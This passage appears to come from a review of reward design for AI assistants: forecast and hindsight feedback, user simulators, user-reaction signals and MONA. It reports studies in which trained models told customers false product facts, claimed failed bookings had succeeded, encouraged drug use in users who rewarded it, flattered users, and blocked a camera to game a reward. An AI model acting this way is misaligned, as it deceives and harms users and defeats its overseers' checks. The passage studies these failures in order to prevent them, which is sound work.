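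Rewarding the call itself also gives an assistant an incentive to make the user feel guilty or to exaggerate how upset the sister must be, since either could make a call more likely. Rewarding actual calls instead of predicted ones would not remove this incentive.

The forecast may work better if raters predict whether the user will understand the main considerations, including how the sister might see the quarrel, and make a choice they still endorse a month later. A decision not to call could then score as well as a call, and a call made out of guilt would score badly if the user came to regret it. This forecast is harder to check because a developer has to ask users whether they endorse their choice, and people often defend what they have already done.

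The user's stated goals offer another safeguard. Suggesting a call serves the goal of a user who has said they want to make peace, but it should have no value or negative value for one who has said they need some distance. Inferred goals are riskier to use because the assistant could attribute to the user whatever goal justifies its advice.

*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes this kind of choice. It argues that AI companies should offer at least one opt-in mode optimised for long-term well-being and keep the ordinary assistant available. Users could pick a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, based on the user's goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or change modes.

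One of their examples is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about a possible romance. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer once, but repeating it for weeks can delay the user from looking honestly at the situation. Rating each answer separately would not reveal this harm.

Anderson and colleagues suggest several training signals that require different amounts of resources. Features of a single reply that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider someone else's perspective, require the fewest. A model that predicts a conversation's eventual outcome from its first part requires more, and its predictions are in effect forecast labels. Comparing whole conversations by how much regret or clarity followed requires the most.

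The paper argues for this mode but does not build or test it. It accepts that opting in doesn't remove all paternalism, because default settings and labels also steer people. Another practical difficulty is that users who most want to hear that they were right may be the least likely to choose the coach.

### Limits and separate requirements

In a weighted sum, enough of one benefit can pay for any harm. Suppose B has a 4% chance of leading the user back into abuse, A has none, and the developer gives this harm a weight of −10. B loses 0.40 and still beats A by 0.40 to 0.05. The developer could instead set a limit, and choose the highest reward only among responses that stay within it:

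$$\max_y R(x,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad p_{\text{serious harm}}(x,y)\le 0.02$$

This excludes B, however well it does on everything else. Excluding B doesn't make A a good answer, so the assistant needs a third response, such as a question about abuse. Anderson and colleagues similarly want explicit limits on unjustified agreement, manipulation and encouragement to escalate a conflict.

A limit can also apply to a benefit, so that the assistant gains nothing by pleasing the user beyond a certain point. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this in *EIBench*, a set of simulated conversations for testing and training models. Each reward is a weighted average of two scores, one for how upset the user is and one for the user's relationship with the assistant. Each score is 0 at the starting state and reaches its maximum of 1 at a realistic good outcome. If a user's anger starts at 80 out of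 100 and a good outcome is 50, ending at 60 scores 0.67, and ending at 50 or lower scores 1.

This matters most when a user pushes the assistant to do something it should refuse. Zhu and colleagues count such a conversation as successful if the assistant keeps its boundary and the user becomes less frustrated, even if the user still dislikes the refusal. The models they tested comforted users well but struggled to hold a boundary under pressure.

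Accuracy also needs protection from this kind of trade-off. PERM includes it in the bystander score. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.9 for empathy and 0.4 from the bystander, while an honest one scores 0.6 and 1. If the penalty's weight is 0.5, both replies earn a reward of 0.60. If the weight is 0.1, the flattering reply earns 0.84 and the honest one still earns 0.60. EmoLLM has a separate reward for factual reliability, and accuracy did improve, but that reward is added to the others, so higher scores elsewhere can still make up for lower accuracy.

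A stricter method is to check accuracy first. Every response that fails the check gets the same fixed score, which is lower than the score of any response that passes. Multiplying an inaccurate response's reward by zero would not work, because rewards can be negative, and zero would raise a negative reward. In the sister example, A should fail the check if it states as fact that the user was right, based on only one side of the story.

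Limits rely on forecasts of rare events, and such forecasts are hard to test. If 2% of users come to serious harm, a follow-up of 400 users will include only about eight cases. Goodhart's law applies to limits too, since training may favour responses whose risks the forecaster underestimates.

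## What training does to forecasts, and showing raters simulated outcomes

A forecast that is accurate when raters make it can become misleading once a developer trains an assistant on it. Raters read the response before they forecast its effects, so its wording can change what they expect. Suppose a new version of response B adds that the sister is surely waiting for a call. The assistant has no evidence for this, but a rater may believe it and predict a warm conversation. Training would then reward the added sentence, even though it doesn't change how the sister reacts.

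*RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) makes this argument against foresight feedback and proposes a remedy. A model simulates what happens after the user acts on a response, and the rater judges the response after seeing the result.

### How a response can raise its own forecast

The argument compares two ways of valuing a response *y*. In simplified notation, let *a_y* be what the user does after reading it. Let *s* stand for the facts that decide how this turns out, such as the sister's mood, and let *U*(*s*, *a*) be how well the user then fares. The two values are

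$$V_{\text{foresight}}(y)=\sum_s b(s\mid y)\,U(s,a_y)$$

$$V_{\text{hindsight}}(y)=\sum_s P(s)\,U(s,a_y)$$

Here *b*(*s* | *y*) is the probability the rater assigns to the facts *s* after reading the response *y*, and *P*(*s*) is the probability used in the simulator, which does not depend on the response. A response can raise its foresight value by leading the user to a better action or by making the rater more hopeful about the same action, but only a better action raises its hindsight value.

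The table applies this to the sister example with invented numbers. A call that goes well counts as +1, a call that goes badly as −1, and no call as 0.

| | Chance of a call | Rater's chance that it goes well | Foresight value | Simulator's chance that it goes well | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response B | 50% | 60% | 0.10 | 45% | −0.05 |
| B with "she is surely waiting" | 60% | 85% | 0.42 | 45% | −0.06 |

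The false assurance quadruples the foresight value and slightly lowers the hindsight value.

This works only if the simulator is not given the response's claims. *RLHS* suggests leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. If the prompt included the claim that the sister was surely waiting, the simulator might generate a warm conversation to match, and the assistant would again gain by exaggerating. Without the claim, the simulator may still be wrong about the sister, but it will make the same error whichever response the user read. If it overestimates how well phone calls go, though, it will reward every response that leads to one.

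Hiding the response works for shopping advice, which affects a customer mainly through what they buy, but not for effects that come directly from the wording, such as a user's immediate relief. To cover both, a developer could have one model read the response and play the user, then give a second model only the user's actions. The description would need some detail, because a user who calls to apologise will get a different reception from one who calls to demand an apology.

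The simulation also has to run long enough. Suppose each step counts for a fraction γ of the one before, and the reward at any step lies between 0 and 1. *RLHS* proves that stopping after *N* steps changes the difference in value between two assistants by at most γ^(*N*+1)/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, this limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50, when the largest possible total reward is 10. The proof doesn't cover the error from simulating the wrong events.

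### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

Training can turn a small bias among raters into a common behaviour, as with the slight preference for response A. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief that the user has expressed or implied.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's mistake with probability *p* and otherwise corrects it. Let *m*_agree be the average of *e*^(*r*/τ) over its agreeing responses and *m*_correct the same average over its corrections, where *r* is the reward and τ is again the strength of the drift penalty. Training that reaches its optimum changes the chance of agreement by

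$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_{\text{agree}}-m_{\text{correct}})}{p\,m_{\text{agree}}+(1-p)\,m_{\text{correct}}}$$

Agreement therefore becomes more common whenever *m*_agree is the larger of the two. If every agreeing response earns 0.5 more than every correction and τ is 0.5, an assistant that agreed 20% of the time before training will agree 40% of the time afterward, while one that agreed 1% of the time will reach only 2.7%. The risk is greatest when the starting model's responses are split between agreeing and correcting.

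Training can make agreeing responses more common even when their average reward is lower than that of corrections. Suppose every correction receives a reward of 1, while 90% of agreeing responses receive 0.5 and the other 10% receive 3, for an average of 0.75. With a strong penalty (τ = 5), training makes agreeing responses rarer. With a weaker penalty (τ = 1), the few high rewards outweigh the many low ones, and agreeing responses become more common.

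The bias arises in comparisons between a response that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. For a Bradley–Terry reward model, Shapira and colleagues measure this bias as the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing response. Strong preferences count heavily in this average. If raters choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, the average is slightly negative, so corrections earn the higher reward on average.

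The team tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. It used factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or objected to the model's first answer. For each prompt, it generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The team then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses per prompt grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing responses had the higher average reward, and less common on the others.

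The proposed correction subtracts just enough reward from agreeing responses to keep agreement at its starting rate. In the example where agreement rose from 20% to 40%, the penalty would be 0.5, the same as the reward gap. Shapira and colleagues have not trained an assistant this way. That would require a reliable detector of agreement, and training might produce responses that agree without being detected.

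Their formula holds for any reward and any feature that a response either has or lacks, so it still applies when the reward is based on forecasts. If responses that promise a good outcome get better forecasts, training will make such promises more common.

### The shopping experiment

The *RLHS* team tested its argument mainly on a shopping chatbot. Each case offers three products from one of ten categories, such as televisions or dishwashers. Every product has a price and eight features, some of which the listing leaves unspecified. The chatbot can see the whole list, but the customer has to ask about features and, in some cases, about prices. The customer has one essential requirement, and then buys a product or leaves with nothing. The team scores the decision as

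$$U=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing}\\ -1 & \text{if the product fails the requirement}\\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price that meets the requirement}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In one case the customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwashers A ($950) and B ($770) have them, and the listing for C ($584) doesn't mention racks. Buying B scores 1 and buying A scores 0.81. Buying C presumably scores −1, since nothing shows that it meets the requirement. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that C had adjustable racks, and the customer bought it.

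Llama-3.1-70B took the place of people in the training, playing the customer, simulating the outcome and acting as judge. It compared conversations with two stores and chose the better service, which gave 11,000 preference pairs for each kind of advice, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. For immediate feedback, the judge chose after the customer's decision but before it was told the outcome. For hindsight feedback, it was first told whether the purchase met the requirement. The team calls training on the immediate labels RLHF and training on the hindsight labels RLHS.

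As training on immediate feedback went on, satisfaction rose and utility fell. With Llama-2-7B as the chatbot, the average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while utility fell to −0.71, which means the simulated customers would have done better to buy nothing. Training on hindsight feedback gave a utility of 0.18. When the much smaller Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes instead, utility was still 0.12, so a modest simulator was enough for this task. The team found the same pattern in advice about restaurants and online courses.

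The team then recruited 200 people and gave each one of ten shopping scenarios and a chatbot trained by one of the two methods. Participants chose questions from a short menu, made their decision, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

| | RLHF (immediate feedback) | RLHS (hindsight feedback) |
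|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row alone gives no reason to prefer either chatbot. The other three rows strongly favour RLHS, and each of those differences is very unlikely to be due to chance. People's first ratings of the RLHS chatbot also tracked how well they had done, while their first ratings of the RLHF chatbot showed no clear relation.

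Real people made these judgements, but about imaginary purchases. The team told participants what they needed, and nobody spent their own money or lived with the product. Most importantly, the product list determined every outcome, so hindsight meant learning a fact that the chatbot already had. No such list exists for outcomes like how a user's sister will respond to a phone call.

The training also relied on a model to stand in for people's preferences. To check it, the team had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The model's preference matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. The preference result is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios, the true rate of agreement with the majority could be as low as about 69%.

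Hindsight feedback had its own weakness. In the dishwasher case, the chatbot trained on it told the customer that only dishwasher A had adjustable racks. The customer paid $950 for a machine that met the requirement and never found out that B also met it for $180 less. A judge who sees only the results of the customer's choice can't penalise the chatbot for hiding a better option. Similarly, in the sister example, simulating a quiet week without a call would not show that a call would have gone well, so a developer would have to simulate both.

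### Would an informed outsider be misled?

The experiment compared judgments made in hindsight with immediate satisfaction. The judge took the customer's place and said which store gave better service. The judge did not have the product list and was not asked for an explicit forecast, such as the chance that the product would meet the requirement. An outside rater might have a more specific question and better information, and either could change the results.

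The information probably matters more. A rater who has the list can see that nothing in it supports the claim about dishwasher C. In the notation above, their belief *b*(*s* | *y*) stays close to *P*(*s*) whatever the chatbot says, so the foresight value is nearly the same as the hindsight value. So we can't tell from the experiment whether hindsight feedback helped because the judge saw an outcome or because it learned a fact that the customer didn't have. To find out, the team could have had forecasters with the product list label the same 11,000 pairs.

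The specific question helps less on its own. A customer who wrongly believes that C has adjustable racks will confidently forecast that it meets the requirement, and the forecast will be as wrong as the satisfaction score. But raters can see from the question which fact to check, if they have a way to check it.

Outsiders may also have less reason to favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that some of the bias arises when raters share the user's mistaken belief and prefer the response that confirms it. They conjecture that training on labels from the people who wrote the prompts produces more sycophancy than training on labels from independent raters, but they have not tested this. It is plausible in the sister example, where the user wants to have been right and an outsider has no stake in it, though an outsider may still think the supportive answer is the kind one.

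When a response is about a family quarrel, a rater outside the family has no product list to check and may believe any confident claim about the sister. The rater may also believe a claim that most siblings make up within a week, unless they look it up.

Even a rater who is hard to mislead leaves training something to exploit. Suppose a forecast is the sum of a response's true effect and an error caused by persuasive wording, that the two are unrelated, and that both follow bell curves with standard deviations σ_effect and σ_error. If a developer selects responses with high forecasts, the share of the apparent improvement that is real is

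$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{effect}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{effect}}^2+\sigma_{\text{error}}^2}$$

If raters' errors vary half as much as the true effects, 80% of the improvement is real, but if they vary twice as much, only 20% is. Immediate feedback in the shopping experiment did worse than either. The exaggerations led customers to buy the wrong product, so the responses that raised ratings most also tended to do the most damage, and the real change was negative.

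A developer can hide the response's claims from human forecasters too. One rater would read response B and estimate the chance that the user will call. A second would read only the user's message, learn that the user calls, and estimate the chance that the sister will react well. Multiplying the two estimates gives the chance of a good call, and the assistant can't raise the second estimate by making promises. This method requires an extra rater, and the first rater would have to note anything in the response that might affect the call, such as advice to begin with an apology. It would still be much simpler than simulating the outcome, and is worth testing against simulation.

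### How developers build and check user simulators

A simulated outcome is still a forecast, but a developer can control the information the simulator receives and run it thousands of times. To forecast well, the simulator must predict both what the user does after reading a response and what happens after that. The main simulators of 2026 address the first task, mostly by predicting the next message a user will type.

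The easiest way to make a user simulator is to instruct an ordinary assistant model to play a user, but such simulators tend to be too cooperative. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested the same GPT-5.5 agent with real people and with simulators on τ-bench, a set of tasks in which an agent uses software tools to help a user. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its interactions with real people, and in 82.4 to 84.4% when leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played the user. With two small general-purpose models, its success rate was about 15 percentage points lower than with real people. Simulators trained to play users came closer, with success rates at most 10.3 points from the human figure.

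Such training usually starts with real conversations, from which the model learns to write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. Phan and colleagues added the notes from ThoughtTrace, so their simulator writes a private thought before each message. They also trained it to imitate 13 habits that make real users difficult, such as withholding their criteria, changing what they want partway through and refusing to answer the assistant's questions.

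In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator to pass as a particular person. A judge model takes the person's earlier messages and two replies, one real and one simulated, and scores from 1 to 7 how likely the simulated one is to be real. The team stopped giving extra reward for scores above 5 because, in early trials, the simulator had learned to produce replies that the judge rated as more human than real ones.

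They then asked 360 people to pick the real reply. In chatbot conversations, people chose the simulated reply 57% of the time (95% interval 52 to 62%). In Reddit discussions, they chose it 50% of the time. People would choose a perfect imitation 50% of the time, so the chat simulator may have exaggerated the traits that people associate with a human writer.

A simulator can also pass as human without forecasting well. "I called her" and "I'm not ready to call" could both pass as genuine messages, so a simulator that wrote each half the time might fool everyone, even if only 30% of such users call.

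Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained simulators to rate each response from 1 to 5 before replying to it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated the ratings in the training data, because most users in the logs had given none. The team then tested the simulators on 909 conversations about maths or writing that real users had rated. The correlation between the simulators' ratings and the users' was 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for similar models that only had instructions to play a user. If the ratings follow bell curves, a simulator with a correlation of 0.40 would rank two random conversations correctly about 64% of the time.

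A simulator can do better when it knows the person's history. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on records from a Chinese short-video platform, with 150 past reactions for each example. The model predicts how someone will react to a recommended item, and its predictions correlated at 0.70 with people's real ratings of films and television on Amazon. It can also predict one person's reactions to several items from the same starting point, and a reward for responses A and B requires this kind of comparison.

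But someone who writes in about a quarrel may have sent only one message, and deciding to call a sister is a more complex reaction than rating a film. When Li and colleagues examined 200 of their simulator's errors, they attributed 48% to choices that were inherently random or depended on circumstances the model had no information about, so a larger model would not remove those errors.

### Whether the gains carry over to people

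An assistant can improve with a simulated user without improving for real users. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by training copies of one small assistant the same way against different simulators. One simulator was a model instructed to play a user, and another was the same model further trained on users' messages in WildChat, a large collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Judge models scored each conversation, and those scores were the reward.

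The team then had 283 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side, choosing the better reply each turn for at least five turns. The table gives the judges' scores out of 100 and how often people preferred each trained assistant to the untrained one.

| Assistant | Score with role-playing simulator | Score with simulator trained on real messages | Preferred to the untrained assistant (%) |
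|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6 |
| Trained with simulator that learned from real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1 |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points, but people saw no clear difference. Training with the more realistic simulator produced an assistant that people modestly preferred (95% interval 54.3 to 61.8%). The second column gave some warning that the first assistant's gain might not carry over to people, since it scored much lower with a simulator it had not trained with. A developer can run that check before recruiting anyone.

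When Suh and colleagues used larger and newer models for the role-playing simulator, the resulting assistants showed no clear improvement on a benchmark of real users' requests. Larger versions of the simulator trained on real messages did produce better assistants. The trained simulator's advantage over role-playing was greatest for creative writing and unclear for maths and coding. Personal advice is probably more like creative writing, because a good answer depends on the person who asked.

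The preferences in this study are still quality labels. People chose between replies as they wrote, and nobody followed up to see whether the personal statement got them a place. The other teams did not test their trained assistants on people. Phan and colleagues trained some agents against their simulator and others against GPT-5.5, then tested both groups on nine other simulated users. The agents trained against their simulator scored 29.5 on average, compared with 26.1 for those trained against GPT-5.5. Naous and colleagues used their simulator's own ratings as the reward, which took less than half the computation of using a separate judge. Their assistant met 41.4% of the requirements on a benchmark after training, up from 28.8% before, but Gemini graded the results.

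Of these projects, only *RLHS* measured how people fared after acting on a trained assistant's advice, and it did so with imaginary purchases. The evidence that simulation can improve an assistant for real people is therefore strongest where a fact determines the outcome. In the sister example, the simulators of 2026 might help predict what the user will write back tonight, but nobody has checked their predictions of a call a week later, or of the sister's reply, against real events.

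### Simulated users who are easy to please

Averaging over many simulated users doesn't make the reward safe if some of them give high ratings however badly they fare. In Gupta (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Downstream Feedback*, a derivation by a single author, a simple formula gives the share of such users that is enough to tip the reward. Let *W*_honest be the average welfare that an honest response produces, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *W*_flattery the lower welfare that a manipulative one produces. Most simulated users report their welfare correctly, but the easily pleased ones give the manipulative response a rating of *G* regardless. The manipulative response earns the higher average once their share exceeds

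$$\varepsilon^{*}=\frac{W_{\text{honest}}-W_{\text{flattery}}}{G-W_{\text{flattery}}}$$

Suppose the honest response produces 0.60, the manipulative one produces 0.50, and easily pleased users always report 1. The threshold is then 20%. If the manipulative response produces 0.59 instead, the threshold drops to 2.4%. So a few easily pleased users can reverse the order of two responses whose real effects are close.

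When the real effects are that close, choosing the wrong response does each user little harm. But these small losses can add up if training keeps finding new ways to please the same few simulated users. Role-playing models are likely to produce such users because they are so cooperative. Adding more simulated users to the panel would not help, because the formula depends on the share of such users, not their number.

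A large panel can also make a forecast look more certain than it is. If a developer simulates the call to the sister 1,000 times and 700 calls go well, the 95% interval is about 67 to 73%. That interval estimates how often the model writes a call that goes well. The share of real calls that go well could be 40%, and another 1,000 simulations would not reveal the difference.

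## Using users' real reactions and outcomes

A developer needs evidence from users to find out how often real phone calls go well. Some of it arrives within seconds, in the user's next message, and some only weeks later, in a survey. The early signals are plentiful but mostly reflect what users think of a response, so they are closer to quality labels than to outcome labels.

| Signal | How often the developer gets it | Delay | Main biases |
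|---|---|---|---|
| Next message | Often, but most contain no feedback | Seconds to minutes | Few users express approval; polite ones hide failures |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Rarely | Seconds to minutes | People who click may be unusual; agreement pleases |
| Return visit | For every user the developer can recognise | Days to weeks | People return because of satisfaction, habit or a worse problem |
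| Survey weeks later | Only from invited users who reply | Weeks | Some users drop out; others forget or defend what they did |

Tracking return visits requires no effort from users, but these visits are the hardest signal to interpret. A user who asks for help with a quarrel with their sister may stop visiting because they have made up, or return every night because the quarrel got worse. Companies can still optimise for return visits. In 2023, Irvine and colleagues reported that choosing replies likely to keep people talking raised retention on the chatbot app Chai by more than 30%. That increase could include both people who enjoyed the conversations and people who had come to depend on them.

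### Reading the next message

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, trained a reward model on users' follow-up messages in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, without paying anyone to compare responses. When a model classified 10,000 follow-up messages, it labeled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Most of the neutral messages that the team checked were new requests.

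Because praise was so rare, the team counted relevant follow-up questions as mild approval. It also had a model look for users who had complained about a justified refusal, which led to 572 corrections. After removing the remaining neutral cases, it had about 186,000 labels on a scale from 1 (rejection) to 4 (clear satisfaction). The reward model estimates the chance that a label *y* is above each of the lower three levels, then adds these chances:

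$$R(x)=1+\sum_{k=1}^{3}P(y>k\mid x)$$

Chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a reward of 2.6. Unlike a Bradley–Terry reward, this number can be interpreted on its own, as the expected satisfaction level.

The larger version scored 69.7% on difficult comparisons designed to catch reward models that respond to style instead of substance, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, however, seven of those eight scored higher than the larger version. Training an assistant against the new model raised the assistant's average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 for a conventional reward model. These benchmarks don't measure how the WildChat users fared.

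Without the 572 corrections, which made up about 0.3% of the labels, accuracy on cases where the assistant should refuse fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Personal advice has the same problem, because a user may complain when response B raises the sister's point of view. A model can often recognise a dangerous request from its text, but the text doesn't show whether the user will be glad of B's advice a week later.

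Politeness causes the opposite error. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), small models did tasks for simulated users by day and retrained each night on the attempts a judge accepted. In one experiment, the judge was a separate model that read shoppers' reactions. It gave its top score when a shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!", even though the assistant had bought nothing. Three of the five assistants trained this way collapsed after a first night of training on one to three such messages.

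A later judge first checked whether the shopper had given a clear verdict. With this judge, four of five assistants scored 53 to 60 out of 100 after two weeks, close to the 63 reached by assistants that learned from the true outcomes. But clear approval was rare, and the assistants learned from only about two attempts a day. By day 60 the four assistants' scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, and Kongsilp could not establish why.

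Reading users' reactions carefully doesn't help when the users don't know what happened. In a customer service test, simulated customers could not see the database the assistant was supposed to change. They often thanked it for work it had not done, and 80% of the attempts it learned from were failures. The larger assistant's success rate fell from 23% to 4%. Assistants that learned from true outcomes also declined, to 13%, so learning from failed attempts may not explain the whole drop. Similarly, a user who thanks an assistant for advice about calling a sister doesn't yet know how the call will go.

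### Interpreting what users do

Users' behaviour can show things they don't put into words, but its meaning depends on the product. Wang, Shi and colleagues studied the AI summaries that search engines show above their results (*From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, 2026). In ordinary search, spending more than 30 seconds on a page is usually a good sign, but when the page is a result below an AI summary, it may mean that the summary left something out or made the user curious about a related topic.

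The team had a language model interpret each action, such as a click or a reworded search, and then estimate the user's satisfaction from 1 to 5. It tested the method on ratings from a pop-up questionnaire in a commercial search engine. The estimates correlated with users' ratings at 0.46, compared with at most 0.32 for automatic quality scores and 0.37 for satisfaction predictions based only on the text.

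That comparison favours the new method, because it had trained on users' ratings and the text-only methods had not. A smaller study of 554 searches by 31 people is fairer, because the same language model made both kinds of prediction without such training. The correlation was 0.41 when the model used behaviour and at most 0.33 when it did not. A developer could use the behaviour-based estimates for users who ignore the questionnaire, but not to score a response before anyone has read it. They also predict satisfaction with a summary, which may be high even if the summary is wrong.

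### Training forecasters on later events

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a model on events instead of satisfaction. The model, Qwen3-32B, read news published before a cutoff date and gave the probability of an event that would be settled days or weeks later. Another model used later news to decide whether the event had happened. With *p* as the forecast and *y* as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, the reward was the log score:

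$$y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

A forecast of 90% scores −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't. A forecast of 60% scores −0.51 or −0.92, so unjustified confidence lowers the score a lot. The model made four forecasts for each question, and training made the reasoning behind the better ones more likely.

After training on 5,120 questions, the model's Brier score on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus fell from 0.247 to 0.179. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so the original model was barely better than that. A model seven times larger scored 0.211 without this training. Training also reduced the average gap between the model's stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 22 to 10 percentage points.

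None of the questions concerned an assistant's effect on a user, but the method could train a forecaster to predict whether a user who has quarrelled with a relative will contact them within seven days. The follow-up survey would supply the answer. These outcomes are harder to establish than the public events journalists report, because a private call stays unknown unless the user mentions it. Turtel and colleagues discarded events that they could not settle with confidence. Discarding every user who doesn't reply could bias the forecaster towards people whose calls went well.

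The developer would still need to assign responses at random, so that the forecaster learns the effect of each response and not just which users tend to call.

### When good reactions reward harm

A developer could skip the forecaster and reward the assistant whenever users react well. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a small Llama model that had already received safety training, using simulated users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. When a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted encouragement.

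The team then changed the therapy conversations so that only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from details of their background and gave them harmful encouragement, while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change.

The team found no reliable remedy. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training material, yet the model did better on safety tests. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. But in the booking conversations, the assistant stopped lying and instead discouraged people from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

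Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how many real people would reward such behaviour, but it does show that averaging over users gives little protection when the assistant can tell them apart. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the outside rater who will judge it, which makes these raters harder to exploit individually. The model can still learn tricks that work on most of them.

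Ratings also depend on what raters are asked to predict. A rater who predicts the user's health in a month has reason to mark down a response that encourages drug use, but one who predicts whether the user will click thumbs-up may be correct and still reward it.

OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with real users in the April 2025 update of GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

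OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But that test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, all of which flattery can improve. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and its release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company trusted the users' reactions and completed the release on April 25, then began withdrawing the update three days later.

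OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user metrics looked good. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it also said it would weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, the company described scoring responses for sycophancy and using those scores as a training reward. It reported that sycophancy was 69% less common in responses to free users than with the latest GPT-4o, and 75% less common in responses to paying users. Those figures describe the responses, so they don't show whether users fared better weeks later.

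### Rewarding a step for its foreseen usefulness

Another risk is that an assistant can learn a first step that looks harmless but sets up a high reward later in the conversation, or in a later one, because ordinary reinforcement learning gives earlier steps credit for later rewards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method to prevent this, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

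Myopic optimisation means that each step earns only its own reward. Non-myopic approval means that an overseer, who may be a person or a model, looks ahead and includes the step's expected usefulness in that reward. Let *r*ᴵ be the immediate reward for action *a* in situation *s*, and *r*ᴬ the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. MONA trains the assistant to choose

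$$\arg\max_a\big[r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)\big]$$

The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action led to, so it is a kind of forecast label. The table uses invented rewards to show how this could change an assistant's first message about the quarrel.

| First message | Reward for the message, including foreseen usefulness | Reward from the next conversation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests talking to a friend as well | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
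| Suggests discussing the quarrel only with the assistant | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training favours isolating the user, because the total is higher. MONA favours the friend, because the later 0.9 doesn't count towards the first message. The assistant can still learn plans that take several steps, as long as the overseer can see why each step is useful.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three artificial tasks, using the same rewards for both.

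| Task | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Easy tests and poor code that passed them | Lower measured reward, but better code on hidden tests |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Summaries whose tone gave away the nationality | Decisions that did not depend on nationality |
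| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Pushed in one box |

MONA can reduce performance. The team designed the loan data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision. The MONA model did about as well as possible without that information, so it scored lower than the model that used it. Here the loss was desirable, but MONA would also prevent a model from learning a good strategy whose early steps the overseer doesn't understand. The team's example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first thought was a mistake. The team did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, in which developers could still mostly detect and correct reward hacking.

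MONA also doesn't stop the assistant from misleading the user within a single response. The assistant can still earn reward by adding that the sister is surely waiting for a call, if the overseer believes it. *RLHS* addresses that problem by showing the judge a simulated outcome, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that basing approval on outcomes can bring back schemes that span several steps. In the loan task, they let a fixed copy of the model finish each application and based approval on the result. The summaries began to reveal nationality again, because the fixed copy responded to their tone.

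Hindsight feedback may help when training scores each reply separately, since the main danger then is a false promise. The case for MONA is stronger when training gives a reply credit for what users do over many later conversations.

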